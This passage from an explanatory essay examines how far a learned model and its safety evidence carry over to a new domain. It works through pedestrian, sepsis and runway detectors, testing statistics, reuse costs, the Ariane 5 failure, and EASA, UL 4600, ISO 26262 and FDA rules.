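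In *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, De Unánue and Sobrino (2026) argue that a model depends on its organisation and moment and is "not transferable". They write mainly about models that governments use to allocate help or set priorities. They accept that pretrained models carry general features, such as visual patterns, from one place to another, but argue that the connection between a model's output and an organisation's data, resources and decisions has to be rebuilt each time.

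This is too strong as a general rule. The driving model trained on three cities improved in a fourth, and code completion lost only 7.5 points on unfamiliar projects. But the argument explains why a model can transfer well and still be useless. A sepsis model may rank patients equally well in two hospitals but be useful only in the one with enough nurses to respond to its alerts.

Local testing has a practical problem: it takes many patients. A hospital needs about 385 sepsis cases to estimate a model's sensitivity (the share of cases it catches) to within five percentage points. If 7% of stays involve sepsis, that means about 5,500 stays. A hospital with 3,000 stays a year would need almost two years, and its patients or procedures could change in the meantime.

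Repeated testing also gets harder once staff act on the model's output. If a nurse responds to an alert and prevents sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. De Unánue and Sobrino describe the general form of this feedback, in which a model changes the data that later versions learn from. A hospital can reduce the problem by running the model for a while before showing its alerts to staff, but it can't easily do this again later because it would have to withhold the alerts.

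Local testing is a better final check than outside testing, because tests at other hospitals, however many, cannot show how the right answers differ at the next one. Outside tests are still worth doing first, because they can expose shortcuts the model has learned and help a small hospital choose a model that is likely to pass its local test. The same applies to shuttles in a new town.

### Remedies and the evidence they need

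The most obvious remedy is more varied training data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) controlled which visual styles CLIP saw in training and found that variety was critical for handling new styles. But adding a style didn't always help with kinds of object that were missing from the examples in that style. By analogy, training on night images without cyclists may do little to help a system detect cyclists at night.

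Varied data also let developers test how a model performs in a new town, by training on all towns but one and testing on the one left out. But each town counts as only one trial. Suppose a developer leaves out each of ten towns in turn and the model passes in every one. If the towns are a random sample of those where the company might operate, the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the model would fail in fewer than about 26% of them. Thousands of extra images from the same ten towns would not improve this figure.

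A second remedy is to adapt the model using unlabelled data from the new domain, which are cheap to collect. In the Boston-to-Singapore experiment, SparseDrive adapted during the test, which removed 10% to 36% of the increase in distance and 8% to 45% of the increase in collisions. The benefit was smallest in Holland Village, where the model did worst. Researchers can also train a model through practice in a new city, without recordings of local drivers. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes models from Singapore that improved substantially in Boston and Pittsburgh this way, using a single set of rewards.

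Adaptation works best when all the data shifts in the same way. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), models that retrained on their own predictions improved at a new hospital, but not on two datasets whose test images came from many domains.

Adapting a model to a new domain can also make it perform worse there. A popular method changes the model until its internal features have the same distribution in both domains. Suppose 7% of patients have sepsis in the first hospital and 20% in the second. A model adapted this way flags the same share of patients in both. If it is perfect in the first hospital, it flags 7% of patients in the second and misses at least 13 of every 20 who have sepsis. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a general result of this kind. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized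 Label Shift* (2020) concludes that such methods are fundamentally flawed when the frequency of outcomes differs between domains.

Engineers can't tell from unlabelled data whether adaptation has worked, so they still need labelled test data from the new town, and they have to keep the model fixed after testing it.

Fine-tuning, which means retraining on labelled data from the new domain, needs the most local data and usually improves performance the most. With enough local data, including the old data may make the model worse. Ben-David and colleagues calculated, for one set of values close to those in their review experiment, that a developer with more than about 3,130 labelled examples from the new domain should ignore the old data. That number comes from a bound for a simple model, so it doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector, but fine-tuning on local data alone can be sensible.

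Fine-tuning produces a different model, and so does retraining on more varied data. If the operator wants one detector for both towns, it also has to repeat the tests in the first town, because retraining can destroy old abilities. Regulators may also treat the change as grounds for a new assessment. Keeping a separate detector for each town avoids the repeated tests, but the operator then has to maintain two models.

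None of these remedies removes the need for test data from the second town. If the limit on missed pedestrians is the same there, checking that the detector meets it with local tests alone would again take about 20,000 independent encounters, whether or not engineers adapted the detector.

### What predicts a large loss

A high score in the old domain is a useful guide for choosing between models. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a strong correlation, across many datasets, between models' accuracy in the old domain and their accuracy in the new one. But all the models can score much lower in the new domain, and the correlation is weaker in some cases, including the tumour task with a new hospital, where a buyer would most want to rely on it.

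How different a new domain looks is only a weak guide to how well a model will perform there. When Teterwak and colleagues compared each test image with its nearest match in the pretraining data, the resemblance predicted accuracy only slightly. A much better predictor was how strongly the pretrained model already associated the image with its correct label. The best method averaged 57% accuracy on images with a weak association and 85% on the others. For wildlife photos, the figures were about 20% and 64%. However, calculating this association requires the correct labels, a drawback it shares with $\lambda$.

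Researchers have also proposed ways to predict the drop in performance from unlabelled data, for instance from a model's confidence in its own answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares these methods and finds that their success depends heavily on how the model was pretrained. They could help an operator decide which of several towns to examine first, but they are too unreliable to replace a test.

The clearest warning signs come from comparing the two domains, which the operator can do before running any tests. The operator should expect worse performance if the second town has conditions missing from the training data, if similar scenes there call for different responses, or if a group the detector handles badly is more common there. The second town has darkness and tram stops, so it shows at least two of these signs.

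A small labelled sample can then show whether the loss is large. If the detector's miss rate has risen from 1 in 6,700 encounters to 1 in 50, engineers would expect about six misses in 300 independent encounters from the second town, and the chance of finding none would be about 0.2%. A sample this small can't show that the detector is safe enough, but it can reveal a serious problem before the operator pays for the other 19,700 encounters.

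## Why reuse saves money and when it endangers safety

The shuttle's operator could avoid the problems of transfer by building a new detector for every town. Few companies would do this, because most of the cost of a learned model comes before it enters service, and reuse spreads that cost over more towns. Reusing the safety evidence also saves money, but only by reducing the testing in each new town.

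### What reuse saves

Training a model costs the same whether it goes into one shuttle or a thousand. Ashmore and colleagues note that a complex model may need weeks of computation on many processors. Assurance is largely a fixed cost too. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software verification tool, puts the cost of certifying a complex avionics system at the strictest level at $25 million or more, and the time at five years or more. At $25 million, certification costs $250,000 per aircraft for a manufacturer that sells 100 and $5,000 for one that sells 5,000.

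Suppose that developing a detector costs 100 units, assuring it for one town costs 40, and adapting it to each further town costs 10 (the numbers are invented). If a share $s$ of the assurance evidence carries over to each new town, the cost of serving $n$ towns is

$$C = 100 + 40 + (n-1)\,\bigl(10 + 40(1-s)\bigr)$$

| Approach | Cost for five towns |
|---|---|
| Build and assure a separate model for each town | 700 |
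| Reuse the model, repeat all the assurance | 340 |
| Reuse the model and half of the evidence | 260 |
| Reuse the model and three quarters of the evidence | 220 |

Most of the saving comes from not developing the model again, which reduces the cost from 700 to 340 without relying on any old evidence. But the developer still gains from claiming that a high share of the old evidence carries over. Raising the claim from half to three quarters saves another 40 units, as much as a complete assurance programme for one town costs. If only half really carries over, each of the four new towns starts its service with 10 units of testing missing, and passengers and pedestrians bear much of the risk.

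Developers are more tempted to overstate how much of their existing safety evidence applies to a new domain when assurance costs more than development, as it may in aviation. If development costs 40 units and assurance 100, claiming that all the evidence still applies saves 100 units. Someone other than the developer should therefore judge how much of it applies.

Actual savings are less certain than the formula suggests. AMASS, a European research project on reusing assurance results, aimed to cut the cost of recertification by 40%, according to a summary from ARTEMIS-IA, an industry association. That figure was not a measured saving, although the European Commission's research portal CORDIS reports that the project validated its results in eleven industrial case studies. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2019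 survey of developers. Of about 30 who had reused software or data, 37% said that reuse had lowered their costs. The rest were split fairly evenly between no change and higher costs.

Making something reusable also costs extra at the start. *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* (Leveson and Weiss, 2004) describes an experiment at NASA's Goddard centre in which the next project reused about 70% of the software. Later projects reused much less, and NASA never recovered the extra cost of making the modules reusable. In the invented example, the company saves 110 units on each further town if half the evidence carries over, so it would recover an extra 200 units spent on reusability only if it reached a third town.

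### Is reusability a safety property?

One can argue that transfer to new domains is a purely economic concern. A detector that works perfectly on the hospital loop and nowhere else endangers nobody on the loop. Making it easier to transfer would help the company's finances but would not make the loop's passengers safer.

Ashmore and colleagues count reusability among the properties to assure, but much of their case for it is about cost. For example, a network that recognises faces already has features for eyes and noses, so developers can cheaply adapt it to detect when an operator is tired. On safety, they say that assurance evidence may carry over, provided that the assumptions behind it hold in the new domain. They also warn that a reused model can still have its original faults, and that showing an existing model has no faults remains an open problem.

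Reuse can make a system safer because experience accumulates faster. If a fault appears about once in 50,000 trips, one shuttle making 40 trips a day would take more than three years to encounter it. Five shuttles running the same model in five towns would take about eight months, and a correction would then help all five towns.

Reuse can also pay for more testing. In the invented example, a company could double the assurance in every town from 40 to 80 units and still spend only 540, compared with 700 for separate builds. But the company doesn't have to spend its savings this way. In the 2019 survey by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues, only 19% of respondents had specifically verified what they reused, and 56% had not (the question didn't apply to the rest). A quarter had found bugs caused by reuse, including some left over from the previous release. Each question had about 30 answers,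 so 19% is about six people. Only 12% of the autonomous components in the survey used machine learning, so the survey is a reason for concern but doesn't measure how often developers of learned models skip these checks.

How easily a model can be moved to a new domain is an economic matter, and ease can even make the model more dangerous by tempting people to skip tests. Safety depends on whether the next user can find out where the model works and what assumptions its evidence rests on. An assessor should ask for that information whenever a developer plans to reuse a model, but can leave it to the company to decide how easy the model should be to move.

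### One fault in every town

Sharing a model also means sharing its faults. Suppose that any newly developed detector has a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden fault, and that such a fault would matter in all five towns:

| | Five separate models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of towns affected | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one town is affected | 41% | 10% |
| Chance that all five are affected | 0.001% | 10% |

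The average harm is the same, but a fault in the shared model affects all five towns at once. If the company discovers the fault, it may have to stop the service in all of them on the same day. But if the company spends some of its savings on assurance and halves the chance of a fault to 5%, the expected number of affected towns falls to 0.25. A shared model can therefore be safer on average and still have a higher risk of failing in every town at once.

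Researchers have studied this problem, called "algorithmic monoculture", mostly in decisions about people, such as hiring. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal theory to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each user while its correlated failures leave society worse off. Town authorities could end up in the same position if each chose the detector with the best test results.

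In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that using a single algorithm makes it more likely that the same people will be shut out everywhere. For shuttles, the worry is that a shared detector would overlook wheelchair users in every town, but five separate detectors would also overlook them if none of their training sets contained any.

Separate products may also share a part. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the hypothesis that models with the same components are more likely to have correlated outputs. If five suppliers all start from one pretrained model, buying from all five may protect a town less than five independent products would. Similarly, a backup computer in a vehicle helps if the first computer breaks, but if both run the same detector, the backup will miss any child that the first one misses.

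### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about half a minute after lift-off on its first flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the breakup to guidance software reused from Ariane 4.

Part of this software aligned the rocket's motion sensors before launch. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that the crew could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project team kept it "for commonality reasons". The board presumed the team thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

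The alignment software calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that might cause an error in such conversions. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values low enough.

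This was true of the horizontal variable on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value exceeded the limit. The backup guidance computer shut down, and the active one, which ran identical software, shut down about 0.05 seconds later. The active computer then sent out diagnostic data, which the rocket's main computer treated as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

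A ground test with simulated signals for Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed the error. Nobody ran one, because the project partners had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the guidance system's specification. In 1992 they also dropped a plan to include the real guidance units in simulations of the whole flight, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted their technical arguments, but saw a definite risk in treating previous use on Ariane 4 as validation.

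More flights of Ariane 4 would not have revealed the problem either, because Ariane 4 could never reach the velocity that triggered the error. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, assume for illustration that the component worked on all 116 flights that Ariane 4 had made by 2003. By the method used for the shuttle's trips, that record would rule out failure rates above about 2.6% per flight on Ariane 4, but the software was certain to fail on Ariane 5's trajectory.

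Nancy Leveson concludes in Communications of the ACM that the software was "perfectly safe in that launcher" and that only a whole system can be safe or unsafe. A change in the surrounding machine alone can make old software dangerous. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Leveson and Weiss point out that the same software error had been harmless in the earlier Therac-20, which had separate hardware safeguards.

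### What is different about learned models

A learned detector can fail in a new town for the same basic reason that Ariane 5 failed. Its developers rely on assumptions that always held in the old domain, so nothing prompts them to write those assumptions down. For example, every pedestrian on the hospital loop may have been walking or standing, while people in the second town sit on the kerb at tram stops. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. Likewise, the detector's specification should include the second town's ODD before anyone decides which tests to skip.

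Other recommendations are harder to carry out. The board wanted engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the code and check the range of every variable. Ariane's engineers could do this because the limit was in a particular line, and they had listed the dangerous variable before deciding not to protect it. A detector has millions of parameters, and nobody can find an assumption about seated pedestrians by reading them.

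A detector's failures are also harder to notice than Ariane's. Ariane's software detected its own error and shut down, whereas a detector that misses someone gives the same output as it would for an empty street. One realistic test would have exposed the Ariane error, because the software failed every time the number exceeded the limit. A detector may find most people at tram stops but miss one in 50, so a single successful test there is little evidence that it is reliable.

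Correcting a learned system is also more likely to affect the rest of its behaviour. An engineer could have protected Ariane's variable without changing how the software handled anything else, whereas retraining a detector on seated pedestrians can change its response to any other image.

For conventional software, Leveson and Weiss recommend reusing the specification instead of the code, because writing new code is cheap compared with rechecking old code. For a learned model, the closest equivalent is to reuse the domain description and the labelled data, add what the new town requires, and train again. This makes changes easier to trace, but engineers still have to test the retrained model.

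### Ways to reuse a component safely

Engineers have developed several methods for reusing a component without losing track of its assumptions. Even with these methods, someone has to assure safety again when the operating context changes. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) finds that even reusing standard patterns for safety cases remains difficult.

The car safety standard ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a component as a **safety element out of context**, which means without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The guideline part of the standard, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), has a chapter on such components. *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, explains the procedure for software. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements and conditions of use, provides evidence that the component meets the requirements under those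 conditions, and records all of this in a safety manual. The buyer checks the assumptions against the real system. If they don't match, the buyer has to add safety measures or choose another component.

Suppose the shuttle's detector came with a manual saying it was designed for a camera two metres above the ground, daylight and a top speed of 25 km/h. The baggage-tug maker would notice that its own camera is only one metre up. But the supplier might not know that the detector also relies on people standing upright, so the manual wouldn't warn that it could miss airport workers who crouch beside aircraft. The manual for a learned component should therefore also describe the training and test data, so that the buyer can check whether any of its own operating conditions are missing from them.

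Reused components often contain functions that the buyer doesn't need, as Ariane 5's guidance system did. ZVEI lists ways to make sure that unneeded code never runs. A buyer usually can't disable an unneeded ability of a neural network in the same way, because the weights that produce it may also contribute to abilities the buyer does need. The buyer can ignore the unneeded outputs, but still has to test the whole network.

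In exceptional cases, ISO 26262 also accepts a good service record (**proven in use**) in place of its normal development process. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the permitted incident rates, which range from 1,000 per billion hours at the lowest safety level to 1 per billion at the highest. Demonstrating these rates at 95% confidence would take about 3 million hours without an incident at the lowest level and 3 billion at the highest. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would need one year for the lowest level and 1,000 years for the highest. The method therefore suits parts already used in millions of cars.

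Schäbe and Braband require the old and new environments to be similar, the component to be unchanged, and users to record all failures and operating times. A learned detector can hardly meet these conditions in a new town, because the environment is different and retraining the detector to suit it would change the component. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) therefore rules out relearning under this method. The method works best for a replacement vehicle that runs the old loop with the same camera.

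The requirement that a component stay unchanged also gives suppliers a reason not to correct known faults, since a corrected component can usually no longer claim its service record. The record may also look better than it should. *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns that people rarely report minor failures, because reporting takes effort and brings them little benefit. Even when the records are complete, an engineering review can overlook assumptions that the designers never knew they were making, as Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Proven In Use*.

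**Product lines and model cards.** A product line is a family of products that a company assembles from shared components. Its catalogue traditionally records whether each product has a feature. *Enhancing Software Product Lines with Machine Learning Components* (Cobaleda, Carvajal and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording how accurate a learned feature is in each context. It also proposes giving every model a *model card*, a short standard document that includes the model's intended uses, out-of-scope uses and supported domains.

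Their example is a fraud detector for online shops that is 95% accurate for domestic payments on weekdays but 75% accurate for international payments at weekends. However, the overall accuracy range given in the example is 88% to 95%, which excludes the weakest context. A buyer who read only that range would expect at least 88% accuracy everywhere.

A field for supported domains is useful only if it is specific. "Urban streets" would cover both of the shuttle operator's towns, but if the field said "daylight, dry or light rain, no tram stops", the operator could see that the second town was not covered. The field should also link to test results for each condition, because otherwise it records only what the developer believes. Cobaleda and colleagues have implemented only part of their framework and have not shown that it prevents unsafe reuse.

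### A narrow domain tested deeply or a wide one tested thinly

A company with a fixed test budget has to choose between covering more conditions and testing each one more thoroughly. The shuttle's detector needs 20,000 independent encounters without a miss to show that it meets its limit of 1 miss in 6,700. If the company can afford 60,000 encounters, it could show this for three conditions, such as dry days, rainy days and dry nights. It could instead test twelve conditions with 5,000 encounters each, but even without a miss, that would only rule out miss rates above about 1 in 1,700 in each condition.

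The overall result would look equally good, because 60,000 encounters without a miss rule out an average miss rate above 1 in 20,000. But if one of the twelve thinly tested conditions has a true miss rate of 1 in 1,700 and is the usual one in a new town, the detector will miss about four times as many people there as the limit allows.

The narrow domain is the better choice when a failure can kill someone, the mix of conditions may change, and the operator can easily avoid the conditions it excludes. The shuttle's operator can avoid darkness by running to a daytime timetable. Income from the daytime service can then help pay for the further 20,000 encounters needed before the operator adds night service.

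A wide domain makes more sense when failures do little harm, as in a system that sorts photographs for a person to check. It also makes sense when engineers have strong reasons to believe that the different conditions in the domain affect the model in the same way, because evidence from one condition is then also evidence about the others.

A domain can be so narrow that it creates danger. In the dry city, driving in light rain causes 10 failures per million trips. The operator could exclude rain from the ODD, but suppose rain starts during 2% of trips and forces the shuttle to stop on the road. If one such stop in 10,000 causes an accident, the narrower ODD replaces 10 failures with 2 accidents per million trips. If one stop in 1,000 causes an accident, the narrower ODD leads to 20 accidents per million trips, and the company would do better to spend its money on testing in the rain.

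## Deciding what must be done again for a new domain

A company that starts with a narrow domain will usually want to extend it later, and then has to decide which parts of the original work it can keep. In the second issue of its *Concept Paper*, EASA answers this question for each objective. Much of the design work carries over to a new place, but almost all of the testing has to be repeated. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, leaves the company to justify its decision in the safety argument, and US medical device rules let manufacturers agree some changes in advance.

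### The impact assessment

Developers train a model for a particular task, on data that match a particular ODD. EASA warns that using it for another task or in another ODD can make its results inaccurate and weaken its generalisation, robustness and stability (a stable model's output changes little when its input changes little). Objective RU-01 therefore asks the applicant to assess the impact of reuse before building the model into a new system. The assessment covers six points, which for the shuttle's move to the second town might look like this:

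| Point | Question about the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Does the new service need the detector to do the same job? |
| ODD | Does the old ODD include tram stops and darkness? |
| Performance | Is a miss rate of 1 in 6,700 low enough in the new town? |
| Documentation | Are the records of data and tests good enough for the required assurance level? |
| Licences | Does the supplier allow this use? |
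| Development level | Would a failure be more serious than in the first town? |

The new domain clearly does not match the original ODD. That doesn't rule out reuse, but the operator's learning assurance plan has to address the difference.

The same model can need a stricter development level in a new place. Where an airport has radio landing guidance, pilots can check a camera system against it. Without that second source, a wrong runway position is more dangerous, and the safety assessment might raise the system from level D to the stricter level C. EASA lets the applicant keep any old records that already meet the stricter objectives and use reverse engineering to produce what is missing. Engineers can reconstruct a missing design description from the finished model, but they can't establish years later that nobody looked at the test images during training unless someone recorded it at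 the time.

### Four kinds of change

EASA distinguishes four kinds of change to a model that it has already approved, and lists which learning assurance objectives apply again after each. If the model learned from labelled data, the list covers 54 objectives:

| Kind of change | Example | Apply again | Credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | Another airport | 42 | 12 |
| Application | Detecting drones as well as aircraft | 54 | 0 |
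| Development environment | A newer version of the training software | 38 | 16 |
| Inference platform | A new computer to run the finished model | 25 | 29 |

"Credited" means that the applicant can rely on records from the earlier project.

Which objectives must be repeated depends on what each change affects. A new onboard computer does not change the trained model, so EASA credits all 15 listed learning objectives and repeats all 11 implementation objectives. New training software does not change the data but may produce a different model, so EASA credits nearly all the data objectives and repeats all the learning objectives. A new airport affects the data and everything that depends on them.

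These counts are a poor measure of effort, because collecting all the data and keeping track of versions each count as one objective. An objective that applies again may also need only a little new work. For a new airport, EASA wants the applicant to focus on how the ODD's boundaries have changed rather than describe the whole ODD again.

Three objectives apply after every change because they require the applicant to confirm that the other checks were complete. One concerns the data, one the trained model and one the installed model (the two model objectives are not among the 54). Stefani and colleagues count the data and trained-model objectives among the sources of EASA's demand for complete coverage, which gets harder to meet as the ODD grows. The amount of extra coverage needed depends on how the ODD is extended. In a domain with ten parameters of five values each, adding a sixth value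 to one parameter creates 45 new pairs of values to cover, while adding an eleventh parameter with five values creates 250.

### A runway detector at a second airport

An aircraft maker has approval for a camera system that finds the runway during an approach to one airport. The runway is 3,000 m long and 45 m wide, on flat farmland where it hardly ever snows. The maker now wants approval for an airport in a mountain valley, where the runway is 2,000 m long and 30 m wide and snow lies on the ground for 60 days a year. (The details are invented, but EASA uses a move between airports as its own example of a change of installation.)

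The engineers first review the requirements and extend the ODD to smaller runways and snow. EASA expects a new airport to change the ranges of existing parameters without adding new ones. It therefore carries over the planned architecture of the learned component and the data quality requirements, such as how sharp the images must be and how accurately people must mark the runway in them.

The engineers repeat the data work. They collect images of approaches to the new airport, label them, prepare them as before and divide them into training, validation and test sets. Some of the old images are more relevant than they seem, because the new runway is two thirds as long and two thirds as wide as the old one. On the same approach angle, it looks the same shape and size from 3 km as the old one did from 4.5 km. But the old images don't show how the detector copes with snow, or with a mountain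 road that resembles a runway.

For the training stage, EASA accepts the existing model architecture, the requirements for the training process and the checks on the training software. The generalisation bounds must be provided again, because a bound calculated for one distribution of images doesn't hold for another. The tests of performance, stability and robustness must also be repeated. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* interprets EASA's objectives as requiring stable and robust behaviour across the entire ODD, including edge and corner cases. Extending the ODD to a new airport changes these cases, so nobody will have tested the hardest ones, such as a narrow runway in snow at dusk, at the old airport.

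These tests can take years. To show at 95% confidence that the detector fails on no more than 1 approach in 1,000, the engineers need about 3,000 independent approaches without a failure. At 20 recorded approaches a day, that takes five months. Showing that the detector also meets this limit in snow takes another 3,000 approaches, and they can record only 1,200 in a winter, so this would take three winters.

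Artificial images could shorten the wait if they resemble the real airport closely enough. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a set of data and benchmarks for autonomous landing, examines a related question by training runway detectors on images from one generator, from all but one, and from all of them. It also compares detectors trained only on runways inside an ODD with detectors also trained on runways just outside it. A maker that expects to expand could run this comparison during its first project, when adding a few smaller runways to the training set takes little extra work.

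Finally, the engineers repeat ten of the eleven implementation objectives, even if the aircraft's computer is the same. This repetition can be useful because a model simplified to run on a small computer might still detect large, dark runways against green fields but miss a narrow one in snow.

EASA leaves it unclear whether the maker may retrain the detector for the new airport. Its note that modifying previously developed models is "not warranted" could mean that the model must stay as it is or that it might not need changing. The list of objectives suggests that retraining is allowed, since several of them make little sense unless someone trains a model.

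EASA also seems to allow too much credit in some cases. It expects no validation of requirements at a new airport, but a shorter runway leaves less room for an error in the touchdown point, so the old accuracy requirement may be too lax. RU-01 should reveal this, because it compares the model's performance with what the new use requires. Someone should then validate the new requirement. If the mountain road causes detection errors, the ODD also needs a new parameter for features that look like runways. The old data quality requirements don't cover that parameter, so the credit for them should lapse too.

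### When the task changes as well

The maker might also want the detector to find vehicles on the runway. This is a change of application, and all 54 objectives apply again, even at the original airport.

A system designed to find runways in camera images may need redesigning to find vehicles on them, because vehicles appear much smaller. If the camera spreads 4,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, a runway 30 m wide seen from 3 km is about 38 pixels wide, while a van 2 m wide covers about 2.5 pixels. Images sharp enough for finding runways may be too coarse for finding vans, so the data quality requirements need revision. If the network shrinks each image to save computing time, the van may disappear, so the architecture may have to change. People must also go through the old images again to mark the vehicles, and they may find very few, since airports try to keep vehicles off runways when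 aircraft are landing.

The safety requirements are different too. A system that can't find the runway can warn the pilots that it has no answer, but one that misses a van on the runway reports that the runway is empty. The engineers therefore have to work out again how often the system can be allowed to miss something, and credit from the runway task doesn't help with that.

### Bought-in models and transfer learning

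A company that buys a ready-made model has no training records of its own. EASA gives it two further objectives. RU-02 requires the buyer to analyse what the model does and confirm that this fits the new system's requirements and architecture. RU-03 requires the buyer to identify functions that the new system doesn't use and prepare to deactivate them. RU-03 is hard to meet in full for a neural network because its unneeded abilities can't simply be switched off.

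The buyer doesn't train the model, so it needs only a test set. For most objectives on the training process, it takes credit from the seller's documentation. If that documentation is inadequate, the buyer has to meet those objectives itself, and buying the model saves much less than its price suggests. The buyer also has to take the documented operating conditions into account when it defines the new ODD.

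The objective on generalisation bounds is one of those for which the buyer can use the seller's documents, which is risky because the seller's bound applies to the seller's data. EASA requires the buyer to verify the bound on its own test set if it still has to convert the model to run on its own computer, but not if the model comes ready to run and already verified on the target computer. In the latter case, the buyer still has to measure the installed model's performance, which would probably reveal a bad mismatch, but nobody has to check whether the bound holds in the new domain.

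EASA gives even less credit for transfer learning. Engineers often keep the early layers of a network fixed, because these detect general features such as edges and colours, and retrain the later layers on the new task. This saves data and computing time. But EASA applies every listed objective on learning and implementation to the resulting model, and nearly all of those on data. It also applies objectives RU-02 and RU-03 to the original model. The main credit it explicitly gives is for methods of explaining the model's behaviour.

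EASA defines transfer learning as adapting a model to a new or adapted *task*, but many engineers also use the term for adapting a model to a new domain. The choice of term affects how much work must be repeated. If the maker retrains its runway detector on images from the valley, it can claim credit for the architecture and the training requirements if it calls this a change of installation, but not if it calls it transfer learning. A regulator should ask what changed in the model and its surroundings before accepting either label.

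None of these rules is binding yet. EASA's September conference paper repeats that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context and to model updates, and suggests that authorities ask applicants what a system should *not* be used for. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the proposed third issue would allow off-the-shelf models under strict limits on how critical their function is. It would also let systems collect experience in "shadow operations", running on real data to show how they perform. The detector at the valley airport could record its 3,000 approaches this way before pilots relied on it.

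### UL 4600 and the safety argument

UL's *Intent and key principles* describes UL 4600 as a claims-based standard that prescribes the topics a safety case must address. The standard has no equivalent of EASA's list. A safety case covers only "a particular application in a specified environment", according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*, so one written for the hospital loop does not cover the second town. The operator has to write a new top claim and then work out which of the old supporting claims are still true.

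That takes a record of what each claim depends on. *ODD Change Management*, from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, argues that engineers must model the operating environment, the documents produced by the safety work and the dependencies between them. The shuttle's engineers could then look up every test, calculation and design decision that relied on daylight, rather than reread the entire safety case and risk overlooking the calculation that allowed the detector to miss 1 person in 6,700. That limit was based on someone stepping into the shuttle's path on one trip in ten, and passengers hurrying for a tram may do so more often.

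UL 4600 also covers conditions that nobody thought to list. An extract on GlobalSpec gives the example of a crowd in the street at a fire, with hoses on the ground, broken traffic signals and injured people calling for driverless taxis. Such scenes are in scope by default, and a developer whose vehicle can't handle them has to exclude them explicitly in the safety case. An operator entering a new town must therefore consider the town's street markets and fires, even if the operator's list of parameters omits them.

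The weakness of this approach is that it depends on the judgement of whoever writes and assesses the argument. Under EASA's list, performance tests apply again at a new airport, whereas under UL 4600 a developer could argue, sometimes correctly, that two towns are so alike that the old tests are enough. UL describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and its lists of points to consider as incomplete. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats UL 4600 and another standard, ISO 5083, as complementary.

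### Agreeing changes in advance

US medical device rules mainly cover changes to the product. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement is impractical for learned models, which developers may want to retrain every few months. In 2022, Congress therefore gave a legal basis to the *predetermined change control plan*. If the FDA authorises such a plan along with the device, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in the plan without another submission.

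In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan for modifying a device to have three parts: a description of the planned modifications; a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them; and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The device has to stay within its intended use. The plan can include modifications that differ between hospitals, so it can cover some changes of environment.

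A plan for a sepsis model might allow the manufacturer to retrain it on each hospital's records. Its protocol could require testing on at least 385 local sepsis cases not used in training, and forbid release if the new version catches fewer than 80% of them. The manufacturer and the FDA would then have agreed on what to repeat at every hospital before anyone knew the results, which removes the temptation to lower the standard where the model does badly.

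But if the retrained version fails, the hospital may keep the original, which could perform even worse there. A good plan would therefore cover testing both versions and what to do if neither passes.

The FDA's rules also leave a gap when nobody changes the model. A hospital that buys an authorised device and uses it as intended generally doesn't need a new FDA review, even if its patients differ from those in the original tests. EASA treats a move to a new airport as a change of installation, which requires new work even if the detector is identical. Epic's sepsis model performed differently across hospitals that shared an owner and software, which suggests that EASA's rule is better here.

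### Does repeating most of the work defeat the purpose?

Reusing a model can save money even if 42 of 54 objectives apply again, because those 42 may not include the most expensive work. In the invented cost example, reusing a model while repeating all of its assurance still cut the cost of serving five towns from 700 units to 340.

The other answer is that the remaining tests can catch a bad design choice but not a false performance claim. Finding a suitable architecture, a way to prepare the data and good training settings can take months of trial and error. If the maker reuses those choices and they are wrong for the valley airport, the detector will do badly in the new tests, and the maker will lose time and money. If the maker instead reuses the old claim that the detector fails on fewer than 1 approach in 1,000, and that claim is false in the valley, nothing reveals the mistake until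 aircraft are landing there. So it is reasonable to accept earlier design work but not earlier performance claims.

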